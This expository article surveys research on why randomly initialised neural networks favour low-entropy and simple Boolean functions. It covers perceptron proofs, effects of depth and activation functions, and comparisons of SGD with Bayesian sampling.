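# The bias of randomly initialised neural networks towards low-entropy Boolean functions

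## Random weights as a probability distribution over functions

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, which are normally set at random before training. An untrained network therefore already computes some function, and some functions come up far more often than others. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that, for the simplest kind of network, an individual function that gives nearly the same output for every input is on average far more likely than one that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. They also proved that extra layers strengthen this bias in very wide networks.

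The result bears on an old puzzle about why trained networks work on data outside their training set. Classical learning theory predicts that a model able to express a great many functions will overfit, matching its training examples but predicting badly elsewhere. Large networks have more weights than training examples and can express almost any function. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this flexibility by training networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of photographs, with random labels. The networks fitted these labels in not much more time than the real ones, as Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) recount in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Networks can therefore learn functions that fit the training data and are useless beyond it, but training on real labels usually finds functions that predict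 better on new data.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the problem with a toy case. The inputs are the 128 strings of seven bits, and the learner trains on 64 of them. About 2 × 10^19 functions (2^64) agree with every training example, and between them they give every possible set of answers on the other 64 inputs. A learner that picked one of these functions uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the unseen half. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over another when both fit the training data, and networks must have a strong one. It also has to suit the problems people set, because every learner does equally badly when averaged over all possible target functions. One possible source of the bias, present before training starts, is the probability that random weights produce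 each function.

### Functions, entropy and the prior

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n strings of n bits. Its truth table lists the inputs in a fixed order with the output beside each, so the column of outputs, a string of 2^n bits, identifies the function. For n = 7, that string has 128 bits, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38.

Write t for the number of inputs that a function f maps to 1, and p for the fraction t/2^n. The entropy of the function is

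H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 bit for an evenly split one. Swapping all the 0s and 1s leaves it unchanged. With seven input bits the values run as follows.

| t | Fraction of inputs mapped to 1 | H(f) in bits | Number of functions with this t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.066 | 128 |
| 14 | 0.109 | 0.498 | about 1.7 × 10^18 |
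| 64 | 0.5 | 1 | about 2.4 × 10^37 |

Nearly all Boolean functions are close to the bottom row because there are far more ways to place 64 ones among 128 positions than to place a single one.

A function with very low entropy must be simple, since one can specify it by listing its few exceptions. Mingard and colleagues showed in 2019 that a function f with t ones in its truth table has a formula with fewer than 2 × n × min(t, 2^n − t) binary connectives (ANDs, ORs and the like). For n = 7 and t = 1, fewer than 14 are enough, but for t = 64 the bound is 896, which barely constrains the function's complexity. A high-entropy function can still be simple, because entropy depends only on the number of ones and not on their arrangement. For example, the truth table 0101... has t = 64 and the maximum entropy of 1 bit, yet its rule is "copy the last input bit", and the formula needs no connectives.

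The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the input-output function that those weights compute. It is many-to-one. The network's raw output passes through a threshold to become a 0 or a 1, and a small change to one weight usually flips none of the answers. Given a probability distribution over weights, the prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f:

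P(f) = ∫ 1[weights θ compute f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In words, P(f) is the share of weight space that belongs to f, weighted by how likely the random draw is to land there. If all functions on seven bits were equally likely, each would have a P(f) of about 3 × 10^−39.

P(f) describes untrained networks, but it is also relevant to trained ones to the extent that the functions that fit the data have roughly the same relative probabilities under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard family of training methods, as under a random draw of weights.

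### Complexity and the coding bound

Simplicity bias is the tendency of P(f) to be higher for individual functions with short descriptions, so defining it requires a measure of description length. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x on a universal computer. A million binary digits of π look patternless but have low complexity because a short program prints them, whereas a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Changing the universal computer shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm can compute K for every string, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt.

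Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, used a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, K, based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans a string and stores each new pattern as a word in a dictionary. Their measure is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward scan, times log₂ of the string's length. Constant strings are an exception and score log₂ of the length, which is 7 for a 128-entry truth table. At the same length, 0101... scores 21 and a run of coin flips scores well over 100. The digits of π would also score high, so the measure can miss regularities that K captures. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses this work on Boolean functions and cautions more generally that even if Kolmogorov complexity were an objective standard of simplicity, any predictor we can run corresponds to some computable notion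 of description length.

The link from complexity to probability goes back to Leonid Levin in the 1970s. Suppose one feeds a universal computer random bits as its program. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, coin flips will spell it out with probability 2^−K(x), and so x is at least that likely to appear. Levin proved that, up to a constant factor, it is no likelier:

2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1)).

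The parameter-function map of a network is not a universal computer, and Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result for ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. The idea is that common outputs can have short codes. If a map is easy to describe, a short program can run through all the inputs, tabulate how often each output occurs, and hand out code words with the shortest going to the commonest outputs. A standard construction gives an output of probability P a code word of about 1 − log₂ P bits, so an output that one input in 1,024 produces gets 11 bits. The program plus the code word is a complete description of the output, and the shortest description can be no longer than that. A high-probability output must therefore be simple. Applied to a network, where the inputs are weights and the outputs are functions, this becomes

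P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

with K(f) now standing for the computable measure, and with constants a and b that depend on the network but not on f.

Dingle and colleagues assume, rather than prove, the step from true Kolmogorov complexity to the stand-in. They present the final formula as an ansatz, an assumed form, and it does well on examples such as RNA folding, a model of circadian rhythms and a model of financial trading. They also require that there be many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and that the map be nonlinear and not produce pseudorandom strings. Most importantly, the map's own description must be short compared with that of a typical output. One of their examples deliberately breaks this last condition by multiplying a 32-bit input by a matrix of random +1s and −1s and thresholding the result. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler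 than the rest, because describing that map means writing out the whole matrix.

Networks appear to satisfy this condition. Describing the parameter-function map only requires explaining how to insert a list of weights into a given architecture and evaluate it on every input. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the length of this description grows only logarithmically with n, whereas a typical truth table takes 2^n bits to describe.

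### What random draws produce

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) and one Boolean output. They confirmed that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions. Then they drew its weights at random, up to 10^10 times for one choice of distribution and 10^7 for the others, and counted how often each function appeared.

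Some functions recurred constantly in the 10^10 draws, whereas if every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Ranked from most to least frequent, the functions followed Zipf's law, in which the item of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r. The curve P(r) = 1/(r ln 2^128) fitted the counts with no adjustable parameter, and the distribution hardly changed between Gaussian and uniform weights of various spreads. Extended over all 2^128 functions, the curve implies that P(f) ranges over about 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation because 10^10 draws can reveal at most about ten.

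A steep ranking shows that the map is biased, but not which functions it favours. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found the same 1/r law in convolutional networks, transformers and other architectures, but also describes a prior with that shape that retains no information about the structure of the inputs and is useless for learning. Learning therefore depends on which functions rank highest. In a sample of 10^8 draws, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the coding bound formed a sloping upper limit on the plotted points. They got similar plots when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean expression they could find, or by how often flipping one or two input bits changes the output, so the finding does not depend on one compression scheme.

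The bound limits a function's probability only from above, so a simple function may still be rare. Even if each simple function has a high probability, a random network may not be likely to produce one, because the complex functions that share the remaining probability may be far more numerous. Dingle and colleagues warn of this, and *A brief note on simplicity bias* discusses it at more length. In 2023, Mingard and colleagues measured how probability is distributed across levels of complexity for networks with seven-bit inputs, whose prior closely resembles that of ReLU networks. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the probability of each falls roughly as 2^−K. These trends nearly cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at any given level of complexity. This is still drastically different from choosing a function uniformly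 at random, which would almost never give a simple one.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested for the bias on photographs instead of seven-bit inputs, using a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. They fixed 1,000 random images from CIFAR10 and treated each way of labelling them 0 or 1 as a function. There are 2^1000 possible labellings, too many to estimate probabilities by counting repeats. They therefore drew the weights of a four-layer network 250 times, recorded the labellings, and estimated the probability of each using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches the behaviour of an infinitely wide network. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, roughly the proportion of images with a close neighbour that the network labels differently. Labellings with a low ratio had much higher probabilities. This is decent evidence that the pattern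 extends to realistic networks, though the sample was small, the probabilities were approximate, and the complexity measure was cruder than the one in the Boolean experiment.

Mingard's post *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* reports an experiment in which a fully connected network sorted 100 images of handwritten digits into two classes, with its weights drawn at random 10^7 times. The most likely labelling had a probability of about 0.05. If all labellings were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^−30. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a prior sharply skewed towards simple functions as a recurring finding for modern architectures.

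### What the bound leaves unproved

This theory does not establish that a network's parameter-function map is biased. The coding bound in its Kolmogorov form would hold even if the map gave each of the 2^128 functions an equal share of weight space. Every P(f) would then be 2^−128, and no 128-entry truth table needs a description much longer than 128 bits. The bound implies only that any functions much likelier than average are simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues had shown by sampling particular networks that such functions exist, but had not derived the bias from how the networks work. Fink, in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, still treats the reason for such bias as a puzzle and offers a theory of it for layered machines built from Boolean functions.

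Mingard and colleagues set out in 2019 to fill this gap, and they list two further weaknesses of the bound. Its rigorous version covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. The bound also depends so weakly on the network that it may miss differences between architectures that matter in practice. Ard Louis co-wrote the Dingle paper, the Valle Pérez paper and the 2019 paper, and Guillermo Valle Pérez co-wrote the last two, so the 2019 work extends one group's argument and is not an independent check on it. It has remained an arXiv preprint, and Mingard lists it as one in the 2025 thesis. The paper replaces description length with entropy, which can be calculated exactly, and begins with the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, where the probability of each value of t has an exact formula.

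## What was proved, and where the bias fails

The main theorem of the 2019 paper is about a perceptron with no threshold term (b = 0), which outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its n input bits is above zero. Mingard and colleagues assume only that the weight distribution is symmetric under sign flips, meaning that reversing the sign of any weight does not change how likely the draw is. Gaussian weights centred on zero satisfy this, and so do weights drawn uniformly from an interval centred on zero. The number t of inputs that the perceptron maps to 1 then has an exact distribution:

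P(t) = 2^−n for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The value t = 2^n cannot occur, because the all-zeros input always has a weighted sum of zero and so gets a 0.

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and lets only their signs vary. The 2^n sign patterns are equally likely and t has 2^n possible values, so t is uniformly distributed if no two patterns give the same t. Let S be the set of positions with positive weights, A the set of positions where a given input has a 1, and B the set of positions that belong to exactly one of S and A. The weighted sum for that input is the total size of the weights in S minus the total size of the weights in B, so the output is 1 exactly when B has a smaller total than S. As A runs through all the inputs, B runs through every possible set of positions once, so t is the number of sets with a smaller total than S. Ties have probability zero, so each S has a different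 rank and therefore a different t.

With weights of sizes 1, 2 and 4, for example, the eight possible totals are the whole numbers from 0 to 7, and t is the sum of the positive weights. A perceptron with weights 1, −2 and 4 therefore maps 1 + 4 = 5 inputs to 1.

The entropy bias follows from this theorem by counting functions. Every t has the same total probability, 2^−n, so the average probability of a function with a given t is 2^−n divided by the number of such functions the perceptron can express. Only one function has t = 0, and n functions have t = 1. Mingard and colleagues expect many more functions to have t near the middle of its range, though they give no general formula. For n = 5, sampling produced 370 functions with t = 16.

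### Two and three inputs

With two inputs, the perceptron can express six functions. Two negative weights give the constant 0 and two positive weights give OR, each with probability 1/4. If the weights have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines the output when both inputs are 1. This gives four more functions: "x₁", "x₂", "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁". Each has probability 1/8 if the weights are independent draws from the same distribution.

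OR (t = 3) and "x₁ and not x₂" (t = 1) both have an entropy of 0.81 bits, yet OR is twice as likely because it is the only function with t = 3, whereas two functions share t = 1. The bias depends on how many functions share each t, and entropy is only a rough guide to that number.

With three inputs there are 32 functions.

| t | H(f) in bits | Functions the perceptron can express | Average P(f) |
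|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 3 | 1/24 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 6 | 1/48 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 6 | 1/48 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 1/48 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 6 | 1/48 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 3 | 1/24 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 1 | 1/8 |

The average probability falls from 1/8 to 1/48 as entropy rises, but not at every step. It is the same at t = 2 as at t = 4, and OR, which now has t = 7, is as likely as the constant 0. Lower-entropy functions therefore tend to be more likely, but this does not hold for every pair of functions.

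### Likely functions and likely outcomes

Under the theorem, a random perceptron is still unlikely to compute a low-entropy function. Such functions are individually more probable on average, but there are fewer of them, and the two effects cancel exactly, so every value of t is equally likely. For n = 7, entropy is below 0.5 bits only when t is at most 14 or at least 114. These are 29 of the 128 possible values, so the total probability of such functions is about 23%. The average entropy of a draw is about 0.72 bits, and roughly half of all draws have more than 0.81. In deeper networks, the number of functions and their individual probabilities also nearly cancel across levels of complexity.

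Even so, 23% is far above the rate for a uniform draw from all 2^128 functions, which would give an entropy below 0.5 about once in 10^20 attempts. Part of that gap exists because the perceptron cannot express most high-entropy functions. The three-input case allows a fairer comparison, and there the preference remains but is much smaller. A uniform choice among the 32 expressible functions gives t = 0, 1 or 7 about 16% of the time, against 37.5% for random weights.

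Mingard and colleagues also turn the theorem into a statement about complexity. A function that needs a long formula cannot have t close to 0 or 2^n, so the probability of a complex function is at most the probability of the values of t that remain. Measuring complexity by the number of binary connectives in the shortest formula, they obtain

P(complexity ≥ k) < 1 − k/(n × 2^n).

For n = 7 and k = 64, the right-hand side is 0.93, which guarantees only that at least about 7% of random perceptrons compute functions with fewer than 64 connectives. Using the formula-length bound in the appendix, which is about half the size of the one used here, would lower 0.93 to about 0.85. The guarantee is weak in absolute terms, but by the paper's estimate a uniform draw would produce such a simple function less than once in 10^19 attempts. The argument also proves that a bias exists, which the coding bound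 assumes.

### Preferences among functions with the same t

The shape of the weight distribution does not affect the distribution of t, but it does affect how the probability of each t is divided among the functions with that t. Mingard and colleagues sampled perceptrons with seven inputs and found that the seven most likely functions with t = 64 were those that copy a single input bit. No function with t = 47 is that simple, and the most likely functions with that t had lower probabilities, even though their entropy is slightly lower.

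The size of this effect can be calculated for weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. To copy a given bit, the perceptron needs a positive weight on that bit and negative weights on the rest, with the positive weight larger than the combined magnitude of the others. The probability of drawing such weights is 2^−n/n!. For n = 5 that is 1 in 3,840, about three times the average for t = 16. Gaussian weights raise the ratio to about ten.

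They propose a geometric explanation. The weights that produce a function form a cone bounded by a list of inequalities, and they conjecture that functions with longer or more complicated lists tend to have smaller cones. They checked how the lists vary for small t, but did not prove the link to probability.

This extra preference matters because entropy bias alone would help a learner very little. In practice it amounts to guessing whichever answer is more common in the training data. Mingard, Pointing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the equivalence between quantum neural networks and perceptrons*, separated the two biases by training several kinds of model on half of the seven-bit inputs, with 100 target functions. Some quantum models favoured only lopsided functions, and they predicted poorly when the target was evenly split but highly structured. An ordinary network with one hidden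 layer was also biased towards structured functions.

### Threshold terms and extra layers

Adding a random threshold term b usually strengthens the entropy bias, but a very small b does not. It changes the output only for the all-zeros input, which now gets a 1 half the time. This halves the probability of the constant 0 function to 2^−(n+1) and makes the constant 1 function possible, with the same probability. As the spread of b increases, b outweighs the inputs more often, and the probability of each constant function approaches 1/2.

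Hidden layers have two effects. The first is to let the network express more functions. With seven inputs, a perceptron with a threshold term can express about 8.4 billion functions, whereas a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units can express all 2^128. Nearly all the added functions have high entropy. If every t (the number of 1s in a function's output) kept a probability of about 1/128, the constant 0 function would be as likely as before, but the average function with t = 64 would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−40.

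The other effect is on the distribution of t itself. Extra linear layers leave it unchanged, but ReLU units push it towards the extremes. In infinitely wide networks with Gaussian weights, the raw outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the correlation ρ between two outputs determines how often they have the same sign. With no threshold terms, each added ReLU layer changes ρ to

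(√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ) / π,

which is higher than ρ unless ρ is already 1. Suppose two inputs start with a correlation of 0, so that they get the same answer half the time. One layer raises the correlation to 0.32, a second to 0.49 and a third to 0.60. The chance of the same answer rises to 60%, 66% and then 71%.

As inputs agree more often, t spreads away from the middle and the average entropy falls. This is the paper's Theorem 5.5, which holds for any set of inputs. Without threshold terms, every added layer lowers the average entropy, or leaves it unchanged if all the inputs are already perfectly correlated. The same holds when the threshold terms have a spread σ_b above 1. With a smaller spread, the proof covers only networks that are already deep enough. Lemma H.8 in the appendix wrongly states that entropy rises, because its proof drops the minus sign from the definition of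 entropy. Restoring the sign gives the fall that the theorem requires.

Unlike the perceptron theorem, this one describes what a random draw will typically produce. In experiments with seven inputs and layers of 64 units, Mingard and colleagues found that the distribution of t became U-shaped as they added layers, though with eight layers it was still fairly flat in the middle. In the limit of great depth, the two constant functions have nearly all the probability, so the statement that was a misreading for the perceptron is correct here. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) treats this as a defect of standard initialisation, because a network that gives every input the same output cannot distinguish them.

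The proofs do not cover convolutional networks, so Mingard and colleagues tested one with four layers and ReLU activations. They drew its weights 100,000 times and recorded how it divided 100 fixed images, either handwritten digits from MNIST or photographs from CIFAR10. The divisions were again biased towards lopsided ones, which suggests that the bias does not depend on the inputs being a complete set of bit strings.

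### Insensitivity to flipped bits

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019) proved a related result in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. They showed that for a wide, random ReLU network with n input bits, where n is large, one must flip at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits on average to reach the nearest input with a different answer. If one flips bits at random instead of choosing the most effective ones, the number needed grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in their simulations. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the corresponding averages are one flip and two.

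For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, these formulas give about 4 carefully chosen flips, or about 260 random ones. Multiple flips are needed because each one changes the network's raw output by order 1/√n, which is small compared with the output's typical size. If successive changes are treated as independent, their total becomes comparable with the output after about n/4 flips. This calculation is heuristic, but the proof also relies on nearby inputs having strongly correlated outputs.

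A function can be insensitive to bit flips without having low entropy. A majority vote over an odd number n of bits outputs 0 and 1 equally often, yet changing its output on a typical input takes on the order of √n flips. Simple functions can also be sensitive. Parity, which indicates whether the number of 1s is odd, has a very short description, but any single flip changes its output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that parity has an exponentially small probability in these networks. Their result therefore supports a bias towards one kind of simple function and counts against the idea that every simple function is likely.

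### Where the bias disappears

The perceptron's entropy bias depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and b = 0, every input has an opposite whose weighted sum has the opposite sign. The perceptron outputs 1 for exactly one input in each pair, so t is always 2^(n−1) and every function has the maximum entropy. Keeping 0 and 1 as the inputs and setting b to minus half the sum of the weights gives the same functions. Mingard and colleagues regard this as a special case caused by symmetry. They found that adding a few ReLU layers or a larger threshold term independent of the weights restored the entropy bias, and that even without these changes the perceptron still favoured simpler functions among those with maximum entropy.

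Changing the activation function, the operation each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, produces a more serious exception. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the sampling experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with 10,000 draws. With ReLU units, a single function accounted for more than 10% of the draws. With erf units, whose S-shaped response levels off at both ends, functions repeated less often as the weight variance increased, and at a variance of 4 no function appeared twice.

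They then calculated what happens in infinitely wide erf networks with 32 layers, the same weight variance and no threshold terms. On inputs of −1 and 1, such a network can compute only odd functions, those whose answer reverses when every input bit does. Every odd function gives each answer on exactly half the inputs, so they all have the same entropy and no entropy bias is possible. Great depth also makes all 2^64 odd functions equally likely.

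Yang and Salman proved that a weak form of simplicity bias always remains. Any function on these inputs is a sum of terms that each multiply together some of the input bits, and a term's degree is the number of bits it multiplies. In a wide random network, a higher-degree term never has a larger expected size than a lower-degree one if both degrees are even or both are odd. But the sizes can be equal, as they are in the 32-layer case, so the theorem does not rule out a uniform prior over odd functions.

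Mingard and colleagues attribute the loss of bias to the chaotic regime, where correlations between different inputs shrink towards zero with depth. Networks with tanh, another S-shaped activation function, have both this regime and an ordered one, where correlations approach 1. In their experiments, the bias weakened with depth in the chaotic regime, while the constant functions gained probability in the ordered regime. They found no sign of a chaotic regime for ReLU. Their depth theorem therefore depends on the choice of activation function and does not hold for deep networks in general.

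Later work on images found the same dependence on design. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, ran photographs of cats and dogs through untrained two-layer convolutional networks. With ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, the networks most often put all the images in one class. With tanh units and average pooling, they most often split the images evenly. The paper presents the phenomenon as new, but Mingard and colleagues had already measured the share of images assigned to one class, which is t divided by the number of inputs. The paper adds a theory of which design choices cause the skew. In this theory, depth amplifies the skew but cannot create it, and adding an offset to the ReLU function can greatly reduce it.

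Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, also affect the bias. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues suggested that one common type, batch normalisation, might make high-entropy functions more likely, but left the question open. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that the effect depends on the layer's position. In ReLU networks, normalising after the activation function gave nearly even splits, both in theory and on CIFAR10 images. Normalising before it, which is common practice, often preserved the skew or made it stronger.

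## Whether the bias survives training, and what kind of simplicity it is

P(f) helps explain trained networks only if SGD finds each function that fits the training data with probability roughly proportional to P(f). In Appendix L of the 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues state this assumption in terms of Bayesian inference.

Let D be a set of m training examples. Suppose one draws weights at random and discards every draw that gets any example wrong. The surviving functions have probabilities

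P(f | D) = P(f) / P(D) if f fits every example, and 0 otherwise,

where P(D) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule with a 0-1 likelihood, meaning that the data either rule a function out or leave it alone. If one function is a thousand times as likely as another before training and both fit the data, it is still a thousand times as likely afterwards. The hypothesis is that SGD produces roughly the same distribution, although it follows gradients and discards nothing.

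Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on this hypothesis in 2018 to predict the errors of trained networks. They used a PAC-Bayes theorem, one of a family of results that bound a learner's error on new data in terms of its prior. For a learner that samples from P(f | D), and leaving out small correction terms, the expected error ε satisfies

ε ≤ ln(1/P(D)) / m.

If all functions on seven bits were equally likely, 64 training examples would give P(D) = 2^−64 and an error bound of 0.69, which is worse than guessing. If the target function alone has a prior probability of 10^−4, P(D) is at least that large and the bound drops to 0.14. For SGD-trained networks on three standard image collections, the bounds were fairly close to the measured errors, and both rose with the share of randomised labels. The 2019 paper presents this as indirect evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence is weak because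 any learner that makes fewer errors than the sampler also satisfies the bound.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

In a direct test, also reported in Appendix L, Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 32 of the 128 possible inputs of a fairly simple Boolean function. The network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. About 8 × 10^28 functions (2^96) fit such a training set. They ran SGD repeatedly, stopping each run when the network got all 32 examples right, and separately drew random weights and kept the draws that fitted. Most functions in the sample had similar probabilities under the two methods.

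Their explanation is heuristic. P(f) varies over many orders of magnitude, and a function that occupies a large region of weight space probably also has a large basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. Such large differences in basin size could outweigh the details of how SGD moves.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, repeated the comparison on real data. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to separate odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They trained the network a million times and counted how often each function appeared. They defined a function by the network's answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 possibilities. Random draws of the parameters would almost never fit all 10,000 training images, so they estimated P(f | D) from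 a million samples of a Gaussian process, the infinite-width approximation to the network.

The two distributions were nearly the same. In both, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two distributions with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. The correlation was also strong when training continued for 64 passes through the data after the network had fitted it.

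This agreement is less surprising than 10^30 makes it seem. Both learners get nearly every image right, so both must concentrate on functions with few errors. The paper also reports that errors on different images are roughly independent, so a function's probability is close to a product of per-image error rates. The result therefore amounts to SGD and the sampler misclassifying the same images at similar rates. That is still informative, but it provides little evidence about functions with many errors, which were too rare to sample.

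SGD and the Gaussian process agreed less in some settings. Randomising 20% of the training labels raised the test error to 13.4% for SGD but only to 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and only 24.3% of SGD runs found a function that the Gaussian process also found. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias in P(f | D) when the data are noisy, which fits their basin argument but also limits the hypothesis to data with a simple pattern. Batch size, the number of examples per training step, also affected the error. Raising it from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67% with one common loss function, but larger batches helped with another. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, because they think the prior explains why heavily overparameterised networks generalise at all and the optimiser accounts for the further improvements that practitioners get.

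### Changing the prior

A match between SGD and the sampler does not prove that simplicity bias makes networks generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 paper, tests this explanation by changing the prior. It uses ten-layer tanh networks, which move from the ordered towards the chaotic regime as the spread of their initial weights, σ_w, increases. At σ_w = 1 the prior resembles that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 the bias is weaker, but the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

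They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. When the target was simple, the σ_w = 8 network made far more errors on the remaining inputs than the σ_w = 1 network. When it was very complex, both did badly. The number of functions grows with complexity, and at σ_w = 8 even a factor of 10^25 does not offset this growth, so complex functions dominate. At σ_w = 1, P(f) falls fast enough to nearly cancel the growth, as in ReLU networks. The 2025 abstract says the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth, whereas the 2023 preprint more cautiously describes the resulting distribution over complexity levels as nearly flat.

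Mingard and colleagues then predicted the outcome of training without running it. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, which is roughly 0.001 for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For each complexity, they computed this probability for the most accurate functions they could find and multiplied it by the prior probability of that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that SGD found, for both values of σ_w and several sizes of training set.

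Changing σ_w alters the prior, but it also alters where SGD starts and how it moves, so the optimiser could be causing some of the extra errors at σ_w = 8. The prediction makes this less likely, at least for seven-bit inputs, because its calculation leaves out the optimiser and still gives the right distribution.

### How much the optimiser contributes

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues argued in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that gradient descent is unnecessary for generalisation. They drew weights at random, kept the networks that fitted a small training set, and reported that these did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and attributed the similar performance to a poor choice of starting weights.

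Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from −1 to 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients vanish and SGD effectively stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 7s using 16 images. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images, and randomly sampled networks that fitted the training data averaged 82.8%. With the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The smaller weights did not help the sampled networks, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change its classifications. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from sampled networks that fitted the data, it improved nearly all of them.

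These figures support a middle position. Guessing would give 50%, so the architecture alone supplies much of the improvement, but SGD then removes more than three-quarters of the remaining errors, an effect too large to call "second-order". Random sampling takes exponentially more computation as the number of examples grows, which limited Peleg and Hein to about 32 images, far fewer than in normal practice. This direct test is therefore infeasible at the scale needed to settle the question. The 2021 comparison used 10,000 images and found a much smaller gap, but it relied on the infinite-width approximation, which Peleg and Hein consider inapplicable to practical networks.

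Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but not when sampled at random, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Deeper networks generalised worse when sampled at random, and the same or worse when trained with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training data, from which Peleg and Hein infer that they compute more complex functions. The 2019 depth theorem suggests another explanation. Deeper ReLU networks more often give every input the same answer, and such a network cannot fit a training set containing both classes.

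Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random sampling can generalise in principle. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded interval, subject only to fitting n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the target function, the error is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

w d W D / n.

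One can embed the small network in the large one in very many ways, and slightly varying the weights of each copy changes the function little. The proof works because these copies and their variants together fill far more of weight space than the networks that fit the data but predict badly. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The guarantee therefore becomes useful with far fewer examples than weights, though it still needs a great many.

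A version of the theorem allows for corrupted labels, but its bound grows with their number times the network's width, so it is weak for wide networks with noisy data. Madhow and Wang show that good generalisation does not require a clever optimiser, but SGD could still improve it, so their theorem is compatible with Peleg and Hein's measurements.

### Which architectures have the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared the bias across architectures in *Neural Redshift*. They drew random weights for many designs and evaluated each network on a grid of real-valued inputs. They measured complexity by how rapidly the output varied across the grid, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply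 with both depth and weight scale.

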